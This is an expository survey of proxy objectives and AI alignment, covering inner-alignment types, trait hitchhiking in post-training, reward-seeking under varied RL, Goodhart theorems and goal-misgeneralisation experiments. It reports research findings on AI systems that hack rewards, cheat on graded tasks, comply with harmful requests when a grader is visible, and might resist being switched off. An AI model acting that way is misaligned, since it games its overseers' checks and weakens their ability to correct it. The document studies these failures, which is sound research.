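In *side-effect alignment*, pursuing the internal objective happens to raise the training objective. For example, a robot that maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor keeps the floor clean until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. An allocator might likewise maximise the number of families it rescues from destitution. While it can only hand out grants, every rescue adds to welfare. If it also controls existing benefits, it can stop a family's payments, wait until the family is destitute and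 rescue it again.

In *instrumental alignment*, raising the training objective is a means of raising the internal one. A robot that maximises the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust, but it may later find that the soil in a potted plant is easier to collect. An allocator that maximises thank-you letters will help people as long as that is the easiest way to get letters. Once it finds that it can require a letter before paying a grant, it will stop considering how much good its grants do.

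Hubinger and colleagues treat these as special cases of *proxy alignment*, in which increasing some quantity advances both objectives. For example, an allocator that maximises tax revenue might spend its budget on clinics, because healthy people earn more and pay more tax. Better health also raises welfare. The two objectives diverge if the allocator gains the power to set tax rates.

In *approximate alignment*, the system's internal objective is the closest approximation to the training objective that its network can represent, rather than a separate quantity. Suppose the training objective is the average logarithm of income, but the network can only sort households into broad income bands and treats everyone below 2,000 alike. A grant of 100 raises log income by 0.18 for a household with 500 and by 0.06 for a household with 1,500, yet the system values the two grants equally.

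*Suboptimality alignment* depends on the system making mistakes. In the paper's example, a robot aims to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence, and it cleans because it wrongly predicts that the dirt it removes will cease to exist. Similarly, an allocator might aim to minimise long-run public spending but give generously to poor households because it wrongly predicts that every grant saves the government more than it costs. Better data would correct this mistake and make the allocator worse for the poor, whereas an allocator with the right objective would use the same data to help them more.

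### How unrewarded habits spread

The nested formula compares finished systems, but training changes a system gradually. Newer work therefore asks which of a system's habits become more common at each step. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, answer this with an equation that the geneticist George Price devised for natural selection. Let $s$ measure how strongly a response shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step changes that response's probability. If the trait depends only on the response itself, the average level of the trait changes by

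$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

Suppose half of an allocator's decisions favour thatched houses, and a training step multiplies the probability of each of these decisions by 1.1 and of every other decision by 0.9. The covariance between favouring thatch and the multiplier is $0.5 \times 1.1 - 0.5 = 0.05$, so the share of decisions favouring thatch rises from 50 to 55 percent. The increase is the same whether the reward was given for favouring thatch or for something that accompanied it.

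Soubki and colleagues call this second possibility trait hitchhiking. They first simulated it with 512 prompts, each with 16 possible responses, and rewarded responses only for their quality. A trait that had no effect on reward still spread if it tended to occur in high-quality responses, and declined if it tended to occur in poor ones.

They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is twice as accurate as a random guess, so a model that is weak at arithmetic does well by relying on it. In this experiment, following suggestions helped earn the reward, as a proxy does, rather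 than just accompanying something else that earned it.

Their estimates closely matched the measured changes, but the equation doesn't forecast a training run, because it is a mathematical identity and calculating $\omega$ requires the model's probabilities both before and after the step. It shows how a trait spread and could help developers notice one that is spreading. A good training score might not reveal the spread, since *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that a hidden shortcut can become more common while a model's normal score stays level or improves.

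### Why varied training may favour seeking reward

Varying the training can discourage narrow proxies. If some poor households have tin roofs and some rich ones have thatch, an allocator that uses thatch to identify poor households will score badly. But varied training may favour a different proxy, the reward itself.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure and compare explanations they had mostly argued about in words. The paper tests it on different training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking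 reward.

Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, divided evenly among the types of task. Learning a trick that works for one type takes 200 attempts at that type, while learning to work out what the grader will reward takes 5,000 attempts at tasks of any type. With ten types, each gets 1,000 attempts, and the system can learn all ten tricks in the first 2,000 attempts overall. With 1,000 types, each gets ten attempts, which is too few to learn any of the tricks, but the system can still learn to work out what the grader will reward because every attempt contributes to that.

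*Physics of RL*, a toy model from 2026, divides a system's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and gives each kind its own success rate and speed of learning. On a single task, reasoning about reward can come to dominate either because it works better from the start or because it improves faster. With many tasks, the outcome also depends on how much progress on one task carries over to others. If reasoning about reward is more successful on average and carries over at least as well as the alternatives, it comes to dominate once training is varied enough, even if it was very rare at first. The rarer it was, the more varied the training has to be.

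Much of this conclusion follows from the model's assumptions. The model treats skill at a task and skill at seeking reward as unrelated, but a system that knows what the grader wants usually still needs the skill to do it. One reader of *Physics of RL* objected that if seeking reward depends on ordinary skill, a system would do better to keep developing that skill. Another pointed out that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks, yet nobody would call it reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking has no special status even among motivations that training favours because they aim at doing well in training. For instance, a system might aim at the reward for a whole training episode or only at the return on a single action.

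Concern for welfare is also a general strategy. If the reward tracked welfare on every task, an allocator that tried to help people would do as well as one that tried to score highly, and variety in the tasks would give no reason to expect score-seeking. Where the reward is mistaken, as when a grader gives full marks to a report that merely looks good, the allocator that aims at the score gains an advantage. So variety is a good remedy for the training gap when the training objective is accurate, but with a flawed objective it may replace many narrow proxies with one broad one. Direct evidence is still limited. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found signs of growing reward-seeking during one OpenAI training run, while *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found none in an open model.

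### Doubts that there is an internal objective

These arguments are easiest to state if a trained system has a single objective that it uses to choose every action. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

Later writers often use a looser vocabulary. In Redwood Research's behavioural selection model, a network is a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the system does in particular contexts. One such pattern might make grabbing more likely when rubbish is nearby. Some patterns amount to motivations because they favour actions the system expects to lead to a certain result, but a system can have several of these without a coherent long-term goal. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that this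 vocabulary may suit language models better because it more closely matches how training shapes them.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude in the worst training environments they could find, and it learned to cheat on many kinds of graded tasks. It still refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, but it would comply if the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The model's objective may therefore depend on whether it identifies its task as graded.

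A bounded agent's choices can also be inconsistent with any single objective. Suppose an allocator gives each grant to the poorer of two households. When their incomes are less than 500 apart, it can't reliably tell which is poorer, so it chooses the household with more children.

| Household | Income | Children |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 |
| B | 1,400 | 2 |
| C | 1,800 | 3 |

It prefers B to A and C to B, because the incomes in each pair are close and it decides based on the children. But it prefers A to C, because A is clearly poorer. No utility function gives B a higher number than A, C a higher number than B, and A a higher number than C. The psychologist Amos Tversky produced cycles of this kind in people's choices in the 1960s. The allocator's rule is still a proxy for welfare, and we can still ask how much welfare it loses, but it doesn't maximise any quantity.

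It is also unclear what an internal objective could consist of when the goal is complex. A chess program has an exact test for winning, but it still relies on learned estimates of how good a position is, because it can't search to the end of most games. Nobody has an exact test for welfare, so a system that aims at it must learn from examples to estimate how good situations are, and those estimates then serve as its objective. This makes it hard to distinguish pursuing welfare inaccurately from pursuing something else. If an allocator's estimates are too high for thatched houses, we could call that a mistake about welfare or a preference for thatch. Railton's condition offers a way to tell, which is to check whether the allocator corrects its estimates when it learns they are wrong.

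Hubinger and colleagues suggest a design that makes the estimates explicit. Engineers would build the search procedure themselves and train a separate model to predict the training objective. Training would then penalise a wrong prediction even when it led to a good action, which removes some of the ways a proxy can go unpenalised. The predictions would still be unreliable in situations unlike those in the training data.

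### Drifting away from the right objective

Even if training gives an agent the right objective, the agent might later lose it. A perfectly rational agent that can rewrite its own program has no reason to adopt a different objective, because doing so would lead to worse results by the standards of its current one. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that being able to modify itself does not harm such an agent. Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak later showed that this is no longer true if the agent sometimes chooses an action slightly worse than the best one.

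Suppose an agent counts each year's welfare 5 percent less than the previous year's and always picks an option within 1 unit of the best. It might accept a change to its own program that has no effect for 50 years and then loses about 13 units, as measured at that time, because those 13 units count for only 1 unit now. If the change took effect after 100 years, the loss could be about 169 units. If the agent couldn't modify itself, it would choose again in year 50 or year 100 and would lose no more than 1 unit, as measured in that year.

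Tětek and colleagues found no such growth over time when the agent's limitation was a faulty model of the world, slightly wrong values or the wrong discount rate. The growth occurs when small errors in the agent's choices combine with discounting. An agent that counted every year equally would avoid it, but would have to plan over an endless future, a problem no algorithm can solve in general.

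## Theorems on when maximising a proxy lowers welfare

Pursuing a proxy does no harm as long as it also raises welfare, whether the agent chose the proxy or acquired it in training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain conditions, pursuing the proxy eventually stops raising welfare. Neth adopts their model but argues that they picked the wrong conditions.

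### What happens to the features a proxy omits

The model describes a state of the world by a list of features, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$. True utility $u(s)$ increases with every feature. Resources are limited, so the agent can reach only states whose cost $c(s)$ is at most zero. Cost also increases with every feature. Each feature $i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$. The proxy $\hat u$ increases with some features and ignores the others, called the unmentioned features.

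Each feature can be one person's well-being. True utility can then be aggregate welfare, and the proxy counts only some people, like the tax register that listed only the richer household.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's changes settle at a state $s^*$ that maximises the proxy, every unmentioned feature is at its lowest value there:

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every unmentioned feature } k.$$

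To prove this, suppose the proxy ignores Bob, and Bob is still above his minimum. Making him slightly worse off leaves the proxy unchanged and frees some resources, because raising any feature takes more resources. The agent can raise the proxy by spending those resources on Ann, whom the proxy does count. The proxy was therefore not at its maximum, so Bob must be at his minimum when it is. The agent needs no ill will towards Bob to do this, because it can raise the proxy by moving his resources to Ann.

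The argument depends on the assumption about cost. If Bob grows Ann's food, letting him starve leaves fewer resources for Ann, and the argument fails. But this protects Bob only as far as he is useful to someone the proxy counts. The theorem also describes only the end point, not how fast the agent gets there or what happens to welfare on the way.

### Two people and 20 units

Neth gives an example with two features, $x$ and $y$. True utility is $x + y$, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

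$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Let $x$ be Ann's well-being and $y$ Bob's. The limit then means that they share 20 units of resources, with at least one unit each, and that every doubling of a person's share adds 1 to that person's well-being. The best state gives them 10 units each, so each has a well-being of about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy is $x$ alone, the agent ends up giving Ann 19 units and Bob one, so Ann's well-being is about 4.25 and Bob's is zero, for a total of 4.25.

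This lowers total welfare by 1.75 if they start at $(3, 3)$, where each has 8 units, but raises it by 0.25 if they start at $(2, 2)$, where each has 4.

Welfare ends higher than it was at $(2, 2)$, but it falls along the way. Suppose the agent first gives Ann the 12 unused units, then takes units from Bob one at a time.

| Ann's units | Bob's units | Proxy | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
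| 16 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 17 | 3 | 4.09 | 5.67 |
| 18 | 2 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 19 | 1 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step. The last three steps raise it by only 0.25 but lower welfare by 1.75 units, nearly all the welfare the agent had gained.

### Compactness and balance

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed *compactness* as a general condition under which optimisation must eventually do harm. It requires that, for any level of utility, the states that reach that level and satisfy the cost limit form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is impossible or very bad. Under this condition, maximising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that a feature the proxy omits can fall far enough. If Bob's well-being could fall to −10 instead of zero, total welfare would end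 at about −5.7.

The paper's example is a recommender system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. In a simulation, total utility rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. The same happened with every other pair of rewarded features.

Neth finds compactness both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm in the actual case. Ann and Bob's situation satisfies it, yet they gain if they start from $(2, 2)$, because Bob's well-being can't fall below zero. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value. If we rescale total welfare to a scale from 0 to 1 and keep the ranking of states the same, the agent acts as before and the outcome ranks just as low, but compactness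 no longer holds.

Neth replaces it with two conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every state that maximises true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Since maximising the proxy puts all unmentioned features at their minimum, doing so can't maximise true utility. *Actual Balance* requires that some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and that every reachable state with this feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then lowers true utility. Actual Balance holds at $(3, 3)$, because no state that leaves Bob at zero is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at $(2, 2)$.

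Actual Balance is a demanding condition when the features are the well-being of many people. Suppose 100 people share 1,000 units, and well-being is related to resources as before. Everyone starts with 8 units, so total welfare is 300. If one person falls to a single unit, the other 99 can share the rest and bring the total to 330. Actual Balance therefore fails, whoever the proxy omits. Maximising a proxy that counts the well-being of only 50 people still lowers the total to 212, because it reduces the other 50 to the minimum at once.

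Neth's argument also works under the weaker condition that every reachable state with *all* the unmentioned features at their minimum is worse than the present one. In this example, the condition holds if the proxy omits at least 16 people. If it omits 15 or fewer, maximising it raises total welfare but leaves the omitted people with next to nothing. A welfare function that gave extra weight to the badly off could rank that outcome below the starting point.

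### Why diminishing returns matter

Some incomplete proxies are harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is $x + y \le 5$, true utility is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. The agent gives everything to Bob and reaches $(0, 5)$, where true utility is 10. This is the best possible state because a unit does twice as much good for Bob as for Ann, however much he already has. Minimal Balance does not hold here, since the best state leaves Ann, whom the proxy ignores, at her minimum.

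The result changes if returns diminish. Suppose $a$ units give Ann a well-being of $\ln(1+a)$, and $b$ units give Bob $2\ln(1+b)$. Total welfare from 5 units is then highest when Ann gets about 1.3 and Bob about 3.7. Giving everything to Bob loses about 9 percent of the maximum welfare.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express the same idea through a feature's *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

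$$\frac{\partial u / \partial s_i}{\partial c / \partial s_i}.$$

In the harmless example, sensitivity is always 1 for Ann and 2 for Bob. In the example with 20 units, each person's sensitivity falls as their share grows, so when Ann has 19 units and Bob has one, a little more would do Bob 19 times as much good as it would do Ann. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under some technical conditions, compactness holds if every feature's sensitivity falls towards zero as the feature grows.

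Extra income usually does less good the more a person already has, so maximising a proxy for aggregate welfare that leaves people out will usually miss the best state. The exception is when the people left out benefit so little from resources that the best state would leave them at the minimum anyway.

### Proxy loss and the price of measuring welfare

If $s_0$ is the starting point and $s^*$ is the state that maximises the proxy, Neth's two measures of proxy loss are

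$$\ell_{\text{ideal}} = \max_s u(s) - u(s^*), \qquad \ell_{\text{actual}} = u(s_0) - u(s^*).$$

With 20 units to share, the ideal loss is 2.40 from any starting point. The actual loss is 1.75 from $(3, 3)$ and −0.25 from $(2, 2)$. Minimal Balance guarantees a positive ideal loss, and Actual Balance guarantees a positive actual loss.

Suppose the agent could measure true welfare and maximise that instead, at a cost of $C$. Neth points out that this is better than maximising the proxy if $C$ is no more than the ideal loss. But the agent can also do nothing. From $(3, 3)$, doing nothing is worth 6, so measuring is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.64. From $(2, 2)$, doing nothing is worth less than maximising the proxy, so the limit is 2.40. An agent should therefore compare the best achievable welfare, minus the cost of measurement, with the welfare from doing nothing or from maximising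 the proxy, whichever is higher. It has to estimate these quantities before measuring welfare, so deciding whether to measure raises the same difficulty as deciding whether to think.

### Proxies that omit nothing

A proxy can lower welfare even if it counts everyone. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every feature but trade the features off at the wrong rates. A state is Pareto-optimal if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The paper proves that for any Pareto-optimal state, however low its true utility, some proxy of this kind leads to it. Giving Ann 19 units and Bob one is Pareto-optimal, so a proxy that counts them both can produce the same result as one that ignores Bob. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI agent has a proxy that includes both the number of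 meals and customer satisfaction, but the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

The theorem shows that such proxies exist, but it doesn't show that they are likely. Suppose the proxy counts both Ann and Bob but gives Ann's well-being too much weight. If her weight is double Bob's, she gets two thirds of the resources, and the welfare loss is 0.17 out of 6.64. If her weight is five times his, the loss is 0.85. The weights have to differ by a factor of 19 before Bob ends up with the minimum. Moderate errors in the weights therefore do little damage here, as in the study of cash transfers, where minimising the poverty gap reduced welfare by 1 percent.

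Errors in the weights can come from how developers collect people's preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that, under a standard model of noisy choice, many comparisons by one person reveal how strongly that person prefers each option. When different people each supply perhaps one comparison, and nobody records who made which, developers can't recover each group's preferences in this way. A proxy fitted to the pooled comparisons need not match average utility.

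A proxy can also be right about nearly every state and wrong about one. In a railway example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two switches, which allow four settings. The proxy assigns the correct value to three of them but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore chooses the crash. Checking a proxy on a random sample of states could easily miss such an error, but a maximising agent would still choose the wrongly valued state.

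### Rare errors and thorough search

A more thorough search is more likely to find the proxy's errors. Suppose an allocator picks the welfare programme with the highest score. The programmes' true effects are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score equals the programme's true effect, except that a data error adds between 100 and 1,000 to the score of one programme in a thousand, at random.

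| Programmes compared | Chance that at least one has an error | Expected welfare from the one chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

Comparing more programmes helps up to a point. After that, the allocator mostly chooses the largest error and ends up doing no better than picking at random. It would do worse than random if errors were more common in badly run programmes.

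Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimisation of the measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are, and that frequent large gaps favour the strong form.

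In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues reported that when they optimised a language model's answers against a learned score, the answers' quality on a better measure rose and then fell. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), later work found related failures when a system simply generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Large, rare errors may not explain those curves. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) found that extreme scores were uncommon in the learned scoring models it examined, and proved that errors without extreme values do not cause such a decline if they are independent of true quality. It therefore suggests that answers with large errors also tend to be bad answers. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) finds that dependence between measure and goal doesn't change the nature of the effect when both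 the goal and the errors lack extreme values. The two papers may concern different forms of dependence, and the cause of the decline remains unsettled.

### Neth's dilemma and the remedies

Neth concludes that anyone who applies decision theory to a real problem faces a dilemma, because the true utility function is usually too complicated to write down and maximise, while a proxy simple enough to use will eventually do harm if his conditions hold. He thinks this makes consequentialist decision procedures self-defeating in the long run. These include cost–benefit analysis and the methods of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The argument does not challenge aggregate welfare as a criterion for which acts are right. How strongly it counts against decision procedures depends on whether an agent has to keep maximising the same proxy.

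One remedy is to change the proxy as the situation changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an agent can reach the best state by repeatedly working on only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity while holding the others constant. Suppose three people have 2, 6 and 12 units. The agent first evens out the 2 and the 12, giving each person 7. It then evens out the 6 and one of the 7s, and continues until everyone has nearly 6.67.

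Neth objects that this requires too much knowledge. The agent must be able to measure every feature at some point, know how much each one matters, and keep features constant while it isn't measuring them. An agent that could do all this would have little need for a proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a less demanding version, in which the proxy includes only the features that currently matter most and the designer updates it before the world has changed much. This guarantees improvement as long as the agent never wastes resources. If the agent might ruin an unmentioned feature for a tiny gain, only switching it off immediately is safe in the worst case.

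Using several proxies helps if they omit different things. If one register lists Ann and another lists Bob, an agent that maximises the lower of the two scores gives them 10 units each, which is the best possible result. If neither register lists Carol, the agent has no reason to leave her anything.

Neth is more sympathetic to stopping when things get worse, which he calls "chill optimization". The agent, or whoever supervises it, only needs to know whether welfare is rising or falling. In the example that started from $(2, 2)$, stopping at the right moment gives a total welfare of 6, but if news of the decline arrives two steps late, welfare has already dropped to 5.17. In practice the delay could be long, since the effects of a grant on a child's life may take decades to appear. Welfare might also fall for an unrelated reason, such as a bad harvest, or rise for an unrelated reason and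 hide the harm. An AI system might also resist being switched off.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a theorem they call Goldilocks' Law, which gives a theoretical basis for stopping optimisation early. Their baseline is the best policy available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or what the designer wants. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can convey about the true objective, optimising some proxy by a limited amount does better than this baseline. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right amount.

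Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much information a fixed objective must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. Suppose a safe result scores at least 0.5, optimising an arbitrary objective scores about 0.01, and any particular outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable. The designer must then supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. That is small compared with modern training datasets, but Marklund and colleagues think realistic requirements are vastly larger, because each outcome is a long and detailed history that is very unlikely to be attainable.

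The bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. This is implausible for welfare, since anyone who knows that hunger is bad for one person can infer that it is bad for millions. Marklund and colleagues consider a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and they expect the requirement to remain prohibitive. They leave other kinds of generalisation for future work.

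### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A supervisor can also limit how far an agent's behaviour departs from behaviour for which the proxy is known to work. *Correlated Proxies* illustrates the danger with a traffic simulation in which an agent controls some of the cars. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. The agent, trained to maximise average speed, learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

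The paper proves a limit on how much harm a correlated proxy can do. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and true reward under the base policy. Let $P$ be how much the agent raises the proxy above the base policy's level, and $T$ how much it raises true reward, both in standard deviations. Let $D$ measure how much the agent changes the frequency of each situation and action (it is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the chi-squared divergence). Then

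$$T \ge \frac{P - D\sqrt{1 - r^2}}{r}.$$

Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the agent raises the proxy by 0.9. True reward rises by at least 0.375 if $D = 1$, but it might fall by as much as 0.375 if $D = 2$. The same improvement in the proxy is therefore more trustworthy when it comes from a smaller change in behaviour. If the agent does something that never happens under the base policy, there is no guarantee.

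The researchers tested agents penalised for departing from the base policy in this sense. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
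| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without the penalty, maximising the proxy was worse than the base policy in every task. With it, the agents did better than the base policy. They achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about 11 percent in the pandemic task. The pandemic proxy omitted the political cost of some decisions, and staying close to the base policy gives an agent no information about how to reduce a cost that its proxy omits.

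Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent to do well under the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Their guarantee is at least as strong as the earlier one, but both rule out harm under the same condition, that $P$ is at least $D\sqrt{1-r^2}$. In five simulated environments, their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with the earlier penalty.

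Both methods need an estimate of $r$, so someone has to measure true welfare at least occasionally under existing practice. An allocator could survey some of the households it already helps and compare their welfare with its proxy, but it could not do this for effects a century away.

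## Experiments with small learning agents

The theorems on proxy loss assume that an agent can find the maximum of whatever it pursues. Researchers have tested whether a proxy can help an agent that can't, using simulated worlds small enough that they could calculate what the best agent would achieve.

### Worms in three corridors

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separate two goals that most research on reinforcement learning treats as one. The designer has an objective, which in their main example is for a simulated bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird has an internal reward, which is what it tries to maximise, and the designer can choose it freely. If $G(R)$ is an agent with fixed abilities and internal reward $R$, the designer wants

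$$R^* = \arg\max_R E[\text{worms eaten by } G(R)].$$

The bird lives in three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one of them. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two.

In the experiment on limited perception, the bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. It can plan any number of steps ahead, but its model of the world uses only what it currently sees, so it can't take into account which corridors it has just checked. Sorg and colleagues compared it with a bird that acts at random and with an unbounded one that keeps track of where the worm could be.

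| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Limited, rewarded for eating worms | 0.0000086 | 1.7 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Limited, best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

A bird given the designer's own reward does far worse than one acting at random. This is probably because once the bird has eaten a worm somewhere, its model predicts that going there sometimes produces food. It keeps going back, although the next worm is always in a different corridor. Each failure lowers its estimated chance of finding food there but never reduces it to zero, and it has no experience of finding food anywhere else.

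The best internal reward was

$$R = 0.147 \times (\text{1 if the bird has just eaten}) + 0.989 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right),$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same apparent situation. Repeating an action from the previous step earns nothing, while repeating one from ten steps ago earns 0.89. Eating adds only 0.147, so this bird mostly seeks out actions that it hasn't tried recently. That takes it through the corridors in turn, which is a good way to find worms because a corridor it has just checked is probably still empty.

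Some of this improvement comes from extra information rather than the change of goal. The count $c$ depends on the bird's history, which its model of the world leaves out, so the reward works partly as a memory. The bird would do better still if the designer could give it a proper memory, as the unbounded agent shows.

In another experiment, the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. When the worm is too far away, every action looks equally good to a bird rewarded only for eating, so it wanders at random. A reward for actions not tried recently makes it explore systematically until the worm comes within range. At some planning depths, this reward helped as much as planning two steps further. The benefit was greatest at intermediate depths. With no planning, both birds acted at random, and with a depth of eight or more, the bird rewarded only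 for eating already behaved optimally.

A third limitation was an inaccurate model. Sorg and colleagues put a dark room in the middle of the grid, covering two squares that the bird couldn't tell apart. A bird rewarded for eating worms kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side, and it ate only 0.0138 worms per step. The best internal reward penalised situations that the model predicted badly and gave a small bonus for rarely tried actions. With this reward, the bird walked around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 eaten by the best agent that avoids the room.

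This reward also worked in a world where a fan blew the bird away from the worm. There it yielded 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0335 for the designer's own reward and 0.0806 for a reward tuned to that world. A proxy that suits a particular limitation may therefore be useful in more than one environment, though two small grids are weak evidence.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a proxy. This is nearly true by definition, since they let the designer of an unbounded agent choose from all possible ways of acting on its history, including the one with which it eats the most worms. The planning experiment shows that the benefit can also disappear for a bounded agent, once it can plan far enough ahead for the task.

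The researchers, not the birds, found these proxies. They picked features they expected to help, simulated birds with many different weights on those features, and kept the weights that led the birds to eat the most worms. The experiments therefore show that a limited agent can do better with a proxy, but not that ordinary training would give it a good one. The search also relied on an exact count of worms, and welfare is harder to count.

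### Including the cost of the search

Searching for a proxy takes computation that the agent could have used for planning. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, asked whether the search is still worthwhile when it and planning share the same limited computation. They divided an agent into an actor, which plans using an internal reward, and a critic, which adjusts that reward according to how well the actor performs on the designer's objective.

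In a world of corridors like the birds', the divided agent did better than a conventional one when the time limit was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, planning directly for the designer's objective worked better. In the board game Othello, learning a reward nearly doubled the time per decision at the most demanding setting, but the divided agent still played better than a conventional agent that used the same time.

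This agent comes close to Railton's condition for pursuing an objective through a proxy. The actor may never use the designer's objective, but the critic changes the actor's reward if that improves the results. To do this, the critic needs frequent and accurate scores. Food eaten and games won can provide them, but effects that are decades away could not.

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar division to protect an agent from misleading hints. The designer supplies a main reward and a hint, such as extra reward for getting closer to a target. An inner process trains the agent on a mixture of the two, while an outer process adjusts the mixture to improve results on the main reward alone. If the hint is misleading, the outer process can reduce its weight to zero.

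### Proxies that fail in new conditions

Ordinary training has no separate critic that checks whether a proxy still works after training ends. Without one, an agent can remain competent in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it in agents trained with neural networks, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

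The best-known example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The designers had specified the right reward, so the failure came from the training levels.

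This failure can be hard to recognise from a success rate. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent still got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it 55.50 percent of the time. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than any aim of getting the coin, could explain the difference. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

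Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to open chests with keys. Chests were plentiful and keys scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. They suggest that it learned to value keys partly because it found them more often than it earned the reward for opening a chest. The birds' reward for untried actions was useful for a similar reason, since it guided them between meals.

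The CoinRun agent may not have had a single internal objective. One of its networks chose actions and another estimated future reward. The second network gave the highest values to positions just before the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made this wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Its actions fitted the goal "move right", while its estimates fitted "get to the wall". Langosco and colleagues do not claim that the agent was a learned optimiser, and goal misgeneralisation doesn't require one.

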